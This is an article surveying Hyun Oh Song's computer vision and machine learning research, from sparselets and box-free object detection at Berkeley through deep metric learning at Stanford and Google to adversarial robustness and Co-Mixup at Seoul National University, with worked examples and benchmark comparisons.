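# Hyun Oh Song: from computer vision research at Berkeley to the Machine Learning Lab at Seoul National University

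## Berkeley, to 2014: detecting objects with less computation and fewer labels

Hyun Oh Song is an associate professor of computer science and engineering at Seoul National University, where he heads the Machine Learning Lab. He now works on making large language models more efficient to run. He began his research as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, working on ways to find objects in photographs with less computation.

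Song earned his bachelor's degree at Hanyang University in South Korea and his PhD at Berkeley in 2014. He was then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory. According to an older copy of his homepage, he joined Kevin Murphy's team at Google Research in July 2016 and started as an assistant professor at Seoul National University in September 2017. DeepMetrics, a health care company he founded, raised its first venture funding in 2021.

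The Samsung Lee Kun Hee Scholarship Foundation paid for five years of his graduate study. At Berkeley he worked with Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher, and Stefanie Jegelka, who specializes in optimization over sets. He spent the summer of 2013 with LEAR, a group at the French computer science institute INRIA. Two INRIA researchers, Julien Mairal and Zaid Harchaoui, co-wrote the paper on learning without boxes that he published the next year.

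### What a detector costs

An object detector takes a photograph and returns labelled rectangles, called bounding boxes, around objects such as buses and dogs. To train a detector in the usual way, people first draw these boxes by hand around every bus and dog in thousands of images.

The detector examines many windows of the image, at different positions and sizes. It turns each window into a list of numbers and computes a score from them. Researchers call such a list an embedding when a model computes it and they treat it as a point in space. A good embedding puts windows that look alike close together, so distance can be used to measure how different two windows look.

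Song's Berkeley papers aim to reduce both the computation needed for all those scores and the work of drawing all those boxes. They mostly use the same benchmark to measure success, PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 everyday classes of object. The usual measure is average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the objects and ranks its correct boxes above its false alarms. The average of this measure over the classes is called mean average precision, or mAP.

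### Sparselets

Around 2012 one of the most accurate detectors was the deformable part model, developed by Pedro Felzenszwalb, Ross Girshick and others. It describes each class by a coarse "root" filter for the whole object and a set of finer filters for its parts. Flexible "springs" hold the parts in place, so a wheel that is a little off its expected position only slightly lowers the score. A filter is a grid of weights. The computer slides it across a map of the image's edge directions, multiplying the weights by the values underneath and adding up the results at every position. This operation is called convolution, and each new class requires more of it. According to the conference poster for *Sparselet Models for Efficient Multiclass Object Detection*, by Song, Zickler and colleagues, a detector with 20 classes performs 1,000 to 3,000 convolutions for every pixel at every scale, and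 filters take up 60 to 70% of the computing time.

*Sparselet Models for Efficient Multiclass Object Detection* (Song, Zickler and colleagues, 2012), the paper behind the poster, starts from the observation that many of these filters are redundant, because detectors for different classes relearn the same corners, edges and arcs. The method learns one small dictionary of generic mini-parts, called sparselets, and rebuilds every part filter from them.

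This happens in two stages. Before any image arrives, an algorithm takes the part filters P₁, P₂, … of the trained detectors and looks for sparselets D₁, D₂, … such that each filter is close to a weighted sum of a few of them:

Pᵢ ≈ αᵢ₁D₁ + αᵢ₂D₂ + …, with nearly all the weights α equal to zero.

Finding the best dictionary and weights together is computationally intractable, so the algorithm alternates between them. With the dictionary fixed, it chooses the weights greedily. It picks the sparselet that best matches the filter, refits the weights, then picks the sparselet that best matches what remains of the filter, and continues until it reaches the maximum number of sparselets allowed. It then fixes the weights and improves the dictionary.

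In the second stage, detection, the computer convolves the image with each sparselet once and stores the results. Convolution is linear, so the response to a weighted sum of sparselets equals the same weighted sum of the stored responses. The detector can therefore compute each part filter's response as a weighted sum of a few stored numbers, without convolving the filter with the image.

Suppose there are N filters of m weights each, K sparselets of the same size, and s nonzero weights per filter on average. The old method takes about N × m multiplications at each position, while the new one takes K × m for the sparselets plus N × s for rebuilding the filter outputs. Only the second term grows with the number of classes, so the reduction approaches a factor of m/s as classes are added. In the 2013 follow-up paper, the detectors for all 20 classes break down into 4,954 small filters of 288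 weights, which are replaced by 256 sparselets. With 16 nonzero weights per filter, the formula gives about 153,000 multiplications instead of 1.43 million, a ninefold reduction, compared with a limit of 18-fold for unlimited classes.

The 2012 paper's headline figure is a speedup of about 32 to 35 times for the whole detector, but this compares sparselets on a graphics processor with the fastest earlier version on an ordinary processor. Song and colleagues credit the hardware with as much of the gain as the sparselets, and they measured it at a very sparse setting. They claimed speedups of up to 25 times without significant loss of accuracy. A year later, in *Discriminatively Activated Sparselets*, Girshick, Song and Darrell (2013) gave lower figures for the same system. It was 15 times faster than the ordinary-processor version and 3 times faster than a plain part model on the same kind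 of graphics processor, with almost no loss of accuracy. They wrote that accuracy drops substantially when the system is pushed a little further.

The threefold speedup is the fairest measure of the idea. It is also about the limit implied by the poster's breakdown of running time, if that breakdown holds on a graphics processor. When filters take 60 to 70% of the time, cutting that time to zero makes the whole detector 2.5 to 3.3 times as fast.

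Even so, the combination was enough to detect all 20 classes on a laptop in real time. The rate was 5 Hz, or five images a second, according to the abstract of a talk that Song, then a doctoral candidate, gave at the *VASC Seminar* of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute.

The dictionary was also useful for classes that had not been used to learn it. *Don't look back* (Song, Fritz and colleagues, 2012), an early version of the work, was built around the case of someone who decides to search a personal media collection for a certain type of car after the computer has already processed the collection. Because the sparselet responses are stored, the new detector needs only its weights. The 2012 conference paper tested this by using a dictionary learned from the PASCAL classes to rebuild detectors for nine others, including sailboats, goats and scissors. With 40 sparselets per filter,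 the rebuilt detectors kept roughly 90% of their average precision. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of compressing such data, kept 12 to 15% with the same number of components. The loss was larger on frames from a much messier video collection, where precision among the top 50 results fell from 0.49 to 0.39, compared with 0.12 for singular value decomposition.

Girshick and colleagues blamed the training goal for the collapse in accuracy when the weights became too sparse. The 2012 method chose weights that made the rebuilt filter resemble the original, but a bus detector has to score buses above everything else. When the approximation is rough, its errors can fall anywhere, including on the boundary between buses and other things. The researchers therefore kept the dictionary fixed, treated the sparselet responses as input features, and retrained the weights directly on the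 detection task.

They tried several ways to keep the weights sparse. The standard method, a penalty on the sum of their absolute values, was hard to tune and did worse. A hybrid worked best. It used the old greedy procedure to choose which sparselets each filter could use, then learned their weights from the task. Its advantage over the 2012 method grew as the weights got sparser, which is where it was needed. The same method also sped up plain image classifiers, by up to about 7 times with 102 classes and nearly 15 times with 257. The formula for computation predicts this increase, because more classes share the fixed part of the computation.

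The 2015 journal article *Generalized Sparselet Models for Real-Time Multiclass Object Recognition* combined the two papers. By then other groups were building on the idea. In *Learning Coarse-to-Fine Sparselets for Efficient Object Detection and Scene Classification*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to train better dictionaries in two passes.

### Learning without boxes

Sparselets don't reduce the work of labelling, since people still have to draw boxes around objects to train the original detectors. In *On learning to localize objects with minimal supervision*, Song, Girshick and colleagues (2014) trained detectors without boxes. Their labels record only whether an image contains each class of object, such as a bus, and the algorithm must work out where the object is. Training from less complete labels like these, which take less work to produce, is called weak supervision.

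A good bus detector could locate the bus in each photograph, and those locations could be used to train a good detector, but neither is available at the start. Most earlier methods guessed where the buses were and improved the guess step by step, so a bad first guess left them stuck with a bad detector. The paper therefore focuses mainly on the first guess. It assumes that windows showing a bus look alike across the bus photographs and that nothing much like them appears in the photographs without buses.

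Turning this into a procedure takes a piece of mathematics that comes back throughout Song's career. Picking a few good windows out of millions is a problem of combinatorial optimization, meaning a search for the best choice among a finite but enormous number of options. Such problems are often hopeless to solve exactly. They become manageable when the score has diminishing returns, so that an item adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. A score F with this property is submodular. In symbols, whenever the set S lies inside the set T, and v is an item outside T,

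F(S ∪ {v}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {v}) − F(T).

Coverage is the standard example. In a case with six photographs and three candidate windows, each window "covers" the photographs where something similar appears. The score of a set of windows is the number of photographs that at least one of them covers.

| Window | Covers photographs | Gain at the start | Gain after A | Gain after A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
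| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | chosen | chosen |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 5, 6 | 2 | 2 | chosen |

A greedy algorithm picks the item with the largest gain at each step. It starts with window A, which adds four photographs. Window B had the second-largest gain at first, but A already covers photographs 3 and 4, so B would now add only one photograph, while C would add two. The algorithm picks C, and the two windows cover all six photographs. Greedy selection doesn't always find the smallest set, but for submodular scores there are proofs of how far off it can be.

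In the real version, an existing program proposes about 2,000 windows per image, and the PASCAL training set has about 5,000 images. For each window in a positive image (one that contains the class), the method finds the most similar window in every other image, positive or negative, and sorts these matches by distance. It keeps the k closest and draws links only to those from positive images. A patch of road has close matches in many negative images, which fill up its list and leave it with few links, while a window showing the front of a bus keeps most of its links.

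The score then counts the windows in each image that the chosen set links to, up to a cap of t per image, and adds up the counts. The full formula can also shrink the reward for each further window in the same image. At t = 1, the method spreads its choices over as many photographs as possible and may include oddities. With a very high cap, it picks the windows with the most links, even if they all show the same view of the same kind of bus. An intermediate cap yields several distinct views, each with decent support. The greedy algorithm adds windows until the score reaches a set fraction of its maximum, and Song and colleagues show that it needs at most about log k times as many windows as the smallest possible set.

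These windows train a first detector. A second stage refines it with a latent support vector machine, a classifier that scores an image by its best window and learns weights that raise this score for positive images and lower it for negative ones. "Latent" refers to the object's unknown position. Relying on the best window alone causes problems because that window is often wrong early in training. The function being optimized also has a kink wherever the best window changes, and fast optimization methods handle kinks badly.

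The paper addresses this by smoothing the maximum, so that windows scoring close to the best one can also get some weight. If three windows score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the ordinary method puts all the weight on the first. With the smoothing parameter at 0.5, the smoothed method gives them weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. At 0.1, the first window has all the weight again.

On the full PASCAL VOC 2007 test, the finished system reached 22.7% mAP, compared with 15.0% for the best earlier result from weak labels. The paper states a relative improvement of about 50%, while Song's abstract for the Carnegie Mellon talk gives approximately 70%. The first stage alone scored 20.3%, a little over two thirds of the gain. An ordinary latent support vector machine raised the score to 22.2%, and the smoothing added the last half point.

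Some of the improvement must come from better features, because the new system described its windows with a neural network and the older ones could not. The paper also reports a fairer comparison on a subset of six classes, in which a rival method for choosing windows used the same proposals and network features. The rival scored 11.6%, and the submodular selection scored 29.0%. The rival selected windows unlike anything in the negative images without checking whether they resembled one another, so it often chose the hurdle in a picture of a horse or the street sign next to a bus. This comparison is good evidence for the selection method, although the overall score of 22.7% is still modest. Scores also varied widely between classes, with 41.9% for bicycles and 0.6% for chairs.

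Later in 2014, in *Weakly-supervised Discovery of Visual Pattern Configurations*, Song, Lee and colleagues extended the approach from single windows to groups of visual patterns that often occur together. They reported better results on PASCAL VOC than all earlier weakly supervised methods.

### Parsimony

The title of Song's dissertation, *Learning with Parsimony for Large Scale Object Detection and Discovery* (Song, 2014), covers both lines of work. The abstract of the Carnegie Mellon talk describes the two projects as cases of "model parsimony", one in training, where a single bit per image replaces the boxes, and one in running the detector, where a shared dictionary replaces thousands of separate filters. Both techniques also greedily pick a small set of representatives from a large and repetitive pool.

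The 2014 localization paper already took its features from a convolutional neural network. Within a few years, networks trained on the whole detection task had replaced deformable part models and the hand-designed filters that sparselets compress. In his next papers, at Stanford and Google and again with Jegelka, Song trained neural networks to produce embeddings.

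## Stanford and Google, 2014 to 2017: learning to measure similarity

As a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, Song wrote two papers with the computer vision researcher Silvio Savarese. He then worked on Kevin Murphy's team at Google from July 2016 until he left for Seoul in September 2017. In both places he worked mainly on deep metric learning, which trains a neural network to give similar inputs nearby embeddings and dissimilar inputs distant ones.

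### Why learn a distance

An ordinary classifier picks from a fixed list of classes. This works for 20 kinds of everyday object, but an online shop may have millions of products with only a few photographs of each. Song, Xiang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding*, point out that with so many classes the computation becomes impractical and each class has too few examples to learn from. Catalogues also change constantly, so a classifier would need frequent retraining. Govindappa (2026), in *Visual Product Search Benchmark*, gives this as a reason why nyris, a product search company, doesn't use classifiers.

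With a good embedding, the shop can compare a customer's photograph with its catalogue and return the nearest images. To add a new product, it only needs to compute embeddings for the new photographs. But two photographs of one chair, from the front and from the side, may look less alike than front views of two different chairs. The network has to learn which differences matter, and what it learns has to carry over to products that weren't in its training data. Researchers therefore train on half the classes in a dataset and test on the other half.

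Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the embeddings are bad. Two older losses were the usual choices in 2015. Contrastive loss takes two images at a time. If D is the distance between their embeddings and α is a fixed margin, the loss is

- D² if the images show the same class,
- max(0, α − D)² if they show different classes.

The first line pulls matching images together, and the second pushes non-matching images apart until the distance between them reaches α. The second line applies this same threshold to every pair, although a search depends only on which image is closer to the query.

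Triplet loss compares the distances from an image, called the anchor, to a "positive" image of the same class and a "negative" image of another class. The loss is max(0, D₊² − D₋² + α), where D₊ is the distance to the positive, D₋ is the distance to the negative and α is the margin. If the positive is 0.8 away, the negative is 0.6 away and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.64 − 0.36 + 1 = 1.28. It falls to zero once the negative's squared distance exceeds the positive's by at least the margin.

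### Every pair in the batch

Networks train on small batches of images. In the setup that Song and his coauthors wanted to improve, the contrastive loss used 64 separate pairs from a batch of 128 images, and the triplet loss used 40 triplets from a batch of 120. But 128 images form 8,128 possible pairs. Running each image through the network takes most of the computation, and a single matrix multiplication then provides most of what is needed to calculate the distances between all the pairs. The word "lifted" in the paper's title refers to going from a short list of distances to the full table.

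The lifted structured loss starts from pairs of images of the same class, called positive pairs. For a positive pair (i, j) it computes

Jᵢⱼ = log( Σₖ exp(α − Dᵢₖ) + Σₗ exp(α − Dⱼₗ) ) + Dᵢⱼ

and for the whole batch

J = (1 / 2|P|) × Σ max(0, Jᵢⱼ)², summed over all positive pairs.

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings of images i and j. The index k runs over all images in the batch whose class differs from that of i, and l runs over those whose class differs from that of j. P is the set of positive pairs, |P| is the number of those pairs, and α is the margin, which Song and his coauthors set to 1. The function exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and log is its inverse.

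A batch might contain two photographs of the same kettle, which form a positive pair at a distance of 0.8, and two negatives, one showing a similar kettle and the other a lamp.

| Negative pair | Distance D | exp(1 − D) | Share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph and similar kettle | 0.6 | 1.49 | 42% |
| Second photograph and similar kettle | 0.9 | 1.11 | 31% |
| First photograph and lamp | 1.5 | 0.61 | 17% |
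| Second photograph and lamp | 2.0 | 0.37 | 10% |

The third column adds up to 3.57, whose logarithm is 1.27. Adding the distance of 0.8 gives Jᵢⱼ = 2.07, and the loss for the batch is 2.07² / 2 = 2.15. To lower the loss, training pulls the two photographs together and pushes the negatives away. The last column shows each negative's share of the push. Most of it goes to the similar kettle, which is the most likely to cause a wrong search result. The lamp gets a smaller share, whereas contrastive loss would not push it at all because it is already beyond the margin.

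A simpler version of the loss would push away only the closest negative. In the example, it would replace the logarithm with 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the largest value of α − D. Song and his coauthors found that training this way got stuck in bad solutions. The logarithm of summed exponentials smoothly approximates the maximum and spreads the push over many negatives. Song had also smoothed a maximum to deal with a similar problem in his 2014 work on learning without boxes.

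Randomly chosen negatives tend to be easy ones, like the lamp, so the method picks a few positive pairs at random and then fills the batch with images of other classes that lie close to them.

### Stanford Online Products

The researchers also needed a test with many classes and few images of each. They downloaded product photographs from eBay and removed duplicates and irrelevant images, such as logos and pictures of phone numbers. The result, Stanford Online Products, has 120,053 images of 22,634 products, or about 5.3 per product. The training half has 59,551 images of 11,318 products, and the test half has 60,502 images of 11,316 other products.

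They also used two existing datasets, one with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and one with 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. For all three datasets, they started from GoogLeNet, an image network already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and trained it further with each loss.

One measure was Recall@1, the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. Another was normalized mutual information (NMI), a score for how well clusters of the test images match the true classes. The paper reports that the lifted loss beat contrastive and triplet loss on all three datasets at every embedding size, but gives most of these results as graphs.

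It does give numbers for one experiment, which varied the batch size. Going from 32 images to 128 multiplies the number of pairs by 16, but Recall@1 rose only from 42.4% to 42.8% on birds and from 46.9% to 49.5% on cars. A batch of 64 did slightly better on cars, at 50.3%. So adding pairs beyond the first few hundred helped little. Batches much smaller than 32 made training unstable.

### Scoring the whole clustering

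At Google, Song returned to the problem with Jegelka, Murphy and Vivek Rathod, another Google researcher. *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (Song, Jegelka and colleagues, 2017) criticizes earlier losses, including Song's own, for using only pairs and triplets of images. If a class has split into two clumps with other classes in between, the clumps should merge. But the push on an image from nearby images of other classes can outweigh the pull from distant images of its own class, which keeps the clumps apart. The paper illustrates this failure with a drawing but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

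The proposed remedy is to score a grouping of the whole batch at once. The score comes from the facility location problem, in which a planner decides where to put a few warehouses so that customers have short trips. Here every image is a customer, and a few images also serve as warehouses, or cluster centres. For a set S of centres, the score is

F(S) = − Σᵢ (distance from image i to its nearest centre in S).

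Shorter trips give a higher score. The loss compares two groupings. One is the correct grouping, which gives each class its own best centre, and its score is F*. The other is the most tempting alternative, meaning the set of centres, equal in number to the classes, with the highest value of

F(S) + γ × (1 − NMI).

NMI runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the grouping agrees with the true classes. The second term gives wrong groupings a bonus, whose size depends on the weight γ, so the correct grouping has to outscore them by a clear margin. The loss is the amount by which the highest value of this expression exceeds F*, or zero if it doesn't.

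For example, two photographs of a cup might lie at positions 0 and 4 on a line, and two of a lamp at 1 and 5. In the correct grouping, the two cups are 4 apart and so are the two lamps, so F* = −8. With centres at 0 and 4, the distances add up to only 2, so F(S) = −2, but each group mixes a cup with a lamp, so NMI is 0. With γ = 1 the expression equals −1, and the loss is −1 − (−8) = 7. If training moves the cups to 0 and 1 and the lamps to 4 and 5, the correct grouping scores −2, no alternative scores higher, and the loss is zero.

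To compute the loss, the algorithm has to find the best alternative grouping in every batch. A batch of 128 images with 32 classes allows about 10³⁰ sets of centres, too many to try. The facility location score is submodular, which makes it suitable for the kind of greedy selection Song had used at Berkeley. The algorithm applies this selection to the expression above, adding centres until there is one per class. The NMI term breaks the submodular structure, but the researchers observed that it stayed small compared with the rest of the expression during training. The algorithm then improves the greedy choice with up to five rounds of swaps, replacing a centre with another image from its group whenever that raises the value. Once the centres are fixed, the remaining expression is a sum of distances, which the network can train on in the usual way.

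This also removes the need to arrange the training data into pairs or triplets. A random batch works as long as it includes at least two classes and at least two images from one of them.

The 2017 paper compares four losses with embeddings of 64 numbers. "Semi-hard" triplet loss chooses negatives slightly farther away than the positive, and N-pairs loss compares each positive with many negatives at once. Each cell gives Recall@1, then NMI, in percent.

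| Loss | Birds | Cars | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet, semi-hard | 42.6 / 55.4 | 51.5 / 53.4 | 66.7 / 89.5 |
| Lifted structured | 43.6 / 56.5 | 53.0 / 56.9 | 62.5 / 88.7 |
| N-pairs | 45.4 / 57.2 | 53.9 / 57.8 | 66.4 / 89.4 |
| Facility location | 48.2 / 59.2 | 58.1 / 59.0 | 67.0 / 89.5 |

Facility location has the highest scores on all three datasets. It leads by about 3 points of Recall@1 on birds and 4 on cars, and on products it beats a well-sampled triplet loss by a third of a point. Song's group had built the products dataset to test the lifted loss, which comes last on it.

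The new loss's lead over the lifted loss may also be partly due to the network. The lifted loss's figures came from the earlier project, which used GoogLeNet, while the new loss ran on a version of the Inception network with batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes training. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) later showed that switching from GoogLeNet to such a network raised Recall@1 on birds from 41.1% to 51.1% before any metric learning.

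Besides Song's work on metric learning, dblp's bibliography page *Hyun Oh Song* lists a 2016 paper with Savarese on domain adaptation, which deals with using models on data unlike their training data. A 2017 paper with Murphy's team applied metric learning to instance segmentation, the task of outlining each separate object in an image.

### The re-tests

Many new losses followed, and their inventors usually reported large gains over the older ones. Three groups then compared losses under equal conditions.

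| Re-test | Lifted structured loss | Facility location loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fehérvári and colleagues (2019) | On birds and cars | On all three datasets |
| Roth and colleagues (2020) | A later variant only | No |
| Musgrave and colleagues (2020) | No | No |

Musgrave and colleagues wrote the best-known of the three. They trained the same network with 13 losses, tuned each on classes held out from the training half, and averaged ten runs. Most losses performed about equally well. Contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, had the highest Recall@1 on birds, at 68.1%. On products it reached 73.1%, compared with 76.2% for the best loss.

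They also looked for the source of the very low contrastive and triplet scores that later papers kept citing, and some seemed to come from Song's 2016 paper. That paper had used only 64 pairs per batch for the contrastive loss and 40 triplets per batch for the triplet loss. It had also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. This undermines the paper's main comparison, because the lifted loss used thousands of pairs per batch. The paper's advice to use the whole batch holds up better than its formula. An old loss with enough pairs and careful tuning can perform about as well as much newer ones.

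In *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020), Roth, Milbich and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing 14 losses. A generalized form of the lifted loss scored 59.6% on birds, 72.2% on cars and 75.2% on products. Contrastive loss did better on birds and cars, with 61.5% and 75.8%, and worse on products, with 73.2%. The choice of examples made a larger difference. Triplet loss scored 67.9% on products with random triplets and 77.4% with triplets sampled by distance. This supports the 2016 paper's emphasis on difficult negatives, but it is little evidence for or against the original lifted formula, which Roth and colleagues didn't test.

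Only Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, tested both of Song's losses. On cars, the lifted loss reached 65.3% Recall@1 and ranked tenth of twelve methods. The facility location loss ranked third with 73.3%, far above the 58.1% in its original paper, and had the best NMI. On products, it reached 64.3%, compared with 74.3% for the leading method. Fehérvári and colleagues write that the facility location loss clusters best on every dataset, but several methods rank above it in their table for products.

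They also found it slow and very sensitive to its settings. Too many classes in a batch destabilized training and too few slowed it down, and they judged the method "unfit for practical applications". Musgrave and colleagues later noted that this re-test hadn't addressed tuning on the test data, so its rankings deserve some caution. The re-test is still the best direct evidence on the facility location loss, and it suggests that scoring the whole clustering helped on some datasets, but that few users would accept the slow training and careful tuning it required.

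NMI turned out to be a poor measure for a dataset with so many classes. Musgrave and colleagues tested untrained networks with random weights on Stanford Online Products and got NMI scores between 73 and 81. The differences of a point or less in the last column of the 2017 results therefore mean very little.

### What remains in use

Google's code for these methods became public. An older TensorFlow library includes both the lifted loss and a clustering loss, according to TensorFlow's *Module* page on metric learning. Song later announced on his homepage that the methods he had worked on at Google were officially available in TensorFlow Addons, a collection of extensions to Google's machine learning software. TensorFlow Addons has since ended, with only minimal maintenance releases planned until May 2024, according to *tfa.losses.lifted_struct_loss*, the documentation page for the lifted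 loss.

The dataset has lasted better, and papers from 2026 still use it. *CouCE* (2026) tests a new training method on the same images of birds, cars and products as the 2016 paper, following the evaluation rules of Musgrave and colleagues. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) uses the product images to compare losses on DINOv3, a recent family of image networks. In *FDSML* (2026), a standard network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained with the Proxy-Anchor loss reaches 79.1% Recall@1 on the product images. Proxy-Anchor compares images with one learned reference point per class instead of with each other.

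Govindappa also calls Stanford Online Products a standard benchmark and includes it in a 2026 comparison of current embedding models, but warns that such public datasets leave out much of what makes product search hard. In the usual test, each eBay photograph serves in turn as the query and the rest as the catalogue. In one of nyris's own tests, the queries are 3,624 photographs of screws, clips and other fasteners, taken in uncontrolled industrial conditions, and the catalogue is 200,496 computer-rendered images of 12,531 parts. Many of these parts differ only in tiny details of shape or size.

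## Seoul, 2017 to 2023: discrete optimization in machine learning, and a medical company

Song started as an assistant professor in September 2017 and built up the Machine Learning Lab. Five years later, the lab was still small, with seven graduate students and one research intern sharing more than 200 graphics processors, according to a September poster from Seoul National University (2022). The poster already lists Song as an associate professor.

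The lab's first papers continued Song's work on embeddings. He lists two with Yeonwoo Jeong, from 2018 and 2019, on making embeddings more efficient to learn and use. The lab then turned to a wide range of other problems, and in many of them it replaced a search over continuous quantities with a choice from a finite set of options, so that it could use the kind of algorithm Song had worked with since Berkeley.

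### How easily image classifiers fail

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers who have a classifier's weights can find such changes quickly by computing the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel slightly would affect the classifier's error. Companies that sell image recognition over the internet keep the weights hidden, so outsiders can only submit images and see the results. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) measured how often classifiers fail under these conditions and how many queries it takes to find a failure.

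Earlier methods used their queries to estimate the gradient, and their performance depended on careful tuning of several settings. Song's group observed that when the gradient is known, the changes it leads to mostly lie at the extremes of the permitted range. They therefore considered only the extremes, which leaves a finite but enormous number of options and removes the need for a gradient.

Greedy algorithms work best when the score is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. The score here is not quite submodular. In the paper's two-pixel counterexample, changing the second pixel adds 0.57 to the score if the first is unchanged, but 1.43 if the first has already been changed. The researchers proved a guarantee that weakens as the score departs from diminishing returns, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

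These compare it with NES and Bandits, two 2018 methods that estimate the gradient. Each cell gives the share of images on which the method found a failure, followed by the average number of queries.

| Test | New method | Bandits | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong answer | 48.0% / 1,261 | 38.6% / 1,877 | 29.5% / 2,872 |
| ImageNet, any wrong answer | 98.5% / 722 | 94.9% / 1,030 | 80.3% / 1,660 |
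| ImageNet, one particular wrong answer | 99.9% / 7,485 | 92.3% / 26,421 | 99.7% / 16,284 |

The new method made an ordinary ImageNet classifier fail on nearly every image, and half of these failures took 237 queries or fewer. The CIFAR-10 classifier, which works on tiny images, had gone through adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. The new method made it fail on about half of the images. A standard method with full access to this classifier's weights found failures on 47.2% of them, slightly fewer than the new method found without access. Hiding the weights therefore added little protection beyond forcing an attacker to make queries.

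The averages understate the new method's advantage, because they include harder images on which the other methods failed. On the ImageNet images where NES also succeeded, the new method needed 376 queries on average, compared with 603 for Bandits.

All of this assumes that the outsider can see the classifier's numerical scores. When a service returned only its final answer, the methods of the time typically needed up to a million queries per image. When the permitted change to each ImageNet image was cut to a fifth of the usual limit, the success rate fell to 81.3%.

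The 2019 comparison does not cover the many methods published since. Square Attack, published in 2020, uses random search. *GreedyPixel* (2025) returns to a greedy algorithm and cites both the 2019 paper and Square Attack.

Song's lab extended its work from images to text in 2022. In 2023 it published a method for finding language model failures with a limited number of queries.

### Protecting a photograph in advance

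After their 2019 paper, Moon, An and Song also worked on defence. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (2021) considers a person who uploads a photograph to a website that labels pictures automatically. Someone who intercepts the photograph could alter it slightly so that the site gives it a wrong or even insulting label. Most defences try to build a sturdier classifier, but this one relies on the owner, who has the photograph first and can change it before sending it.

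For example, suppose images lie along a line, and the classifier labels those above 0 "cat" and those below 0 "dog". An attacker who can move an image by up to 5 can take a photograph of a cat from 3 to −2, where it is labeled "dog". But if the owner first moves the photograph by 5, to 8, the attacker can only bring it back to 3, where it is still labeled "cat".

Real images have thousands of dimensions, so the right direction is much harder to find. The algorithm simulates several attacks on the current version of the photograph and calculates how to change it so that those attacks do less damage. It makes a small change of this kind and then repeats the process, always staying within a set distance of the original. In symbols, it looks for a protected image r that minimizes

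the maximum of L(a, c) over all images a within distance ε of r,

while r stays within distance δ of the original. Here L is the classifier's loss, c is the label it gave the original, ε is the attacker's limit and δ is the owner's. This is a continuous problem, so the paper is an exception to the lab's habit of turning problems into discrete choices.

The tests gave the owner and the attacker the same limit on how much they could change each pixel. The table shows accuracy for classifiers that had already been adversarially trained. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

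| Images | No attack | Attack, no protection | Attack, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 51.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 56.2% | 27.5% | 47.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the protection recovers about 86% of the accuracy lost to the attack, and on ImageNet about 68%. Because users rarely label their photographs, the algorithm protects whatever answer the classifier gave at first, even if that answer was wrong.

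Moon and colleagues also trained classifiers for this use. Ordinary adversarial training pushes every training image away from the boundary between classes, which lowers accuracy on normal images. Their version first moves each training image in a helpful direction, as the owner would, and then requires it to withstand an attack. On ImageNet, accuracy rose to 61.0% without an attack but only to 48.2% under attack.

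An attacker who knows about the protection might try to reconstruct the original photograph and start from there. Such an attack counts as successful only if the result lies within ε of the original, which the attacker has never seen. In the example, the attacker would have to land between −2 and 0 without knowing that the photograph started at 3. When the limit applied to each pixel, these attacks had no effect on accuracy. But a single pixel outside the limit disqualifies an attack, so this result depends heavily on the counting rule. When the limit applied to the total change across the image, the attacks reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 79.5%, still above the 71.2% without protection.

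The method can also strengthen the guarantee given by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Smoothing makes it possible to prove that no change to the image below a certain size will alter that answer. Protection raised the share of images with both a correct answer and such a proof from 55.6% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.7% to 27.9% on ImageNet.

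The biggest practical obstacle is probably access to the website's classifier. The algorithm requires the classifier's gradients, so the owner would need a copy of the model or a protection tool from the website.

### Mixing training images

*Co-Mixup* is a better example of the lab's discrete approach. It deals with networks that fit their training images well but do worse on new ones. One remedy, mixup, blends pairs of training images and trains the network to output the proportions of the blend, such as 60% dog and 40% cat. A variant, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. If the rectangle comes from a photo of a cat but contains only grass, the network is trained to identify the grass as a cat.

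In 2020 the lab published *Puzzle Mix*, which looks for the salient parts of two images and tries to keep them in the blend. A region's salience is how strongly the network's loss changes when that region changes. *Co-Mixup* (Kim, Choo et al., 2021) extended this from pairs of images to whole batches.

The method divides each image into a grid of 4 × 4 cells. For every cell of every new image, it has to choose which training image to copy from. It looks for the choices with the lowest total cost:

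cost = −(salience kept) + β × (breaks between neighbouring cells) + γ × max(τ, overlap between new images) + (a term that favours certain mixing proportions).

The first term rewards new images that contain the important parts of the old ones. The second discourages a patchwork by adding a penalty wherever two neighbouring cells come from different images. The coefficients β and γ weight the second and third terms.

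Without the third term, every new image would be the same, since the best choice for one would be the best choice for all. To compute a simple version of the overlap between two new images, the algorithm multiplies the numbers of cells they copy from each source and adds up the products. If one new image has eight cells of dog and eight of cat, and another has eight of dog and eight of bird, their overlap is 8 × 8 = 64. If the second uses a bird and a car, the overlap is zero. The full version also encourages combinations of images whose salient parts lie in different places, so that one doesn't cover the other.

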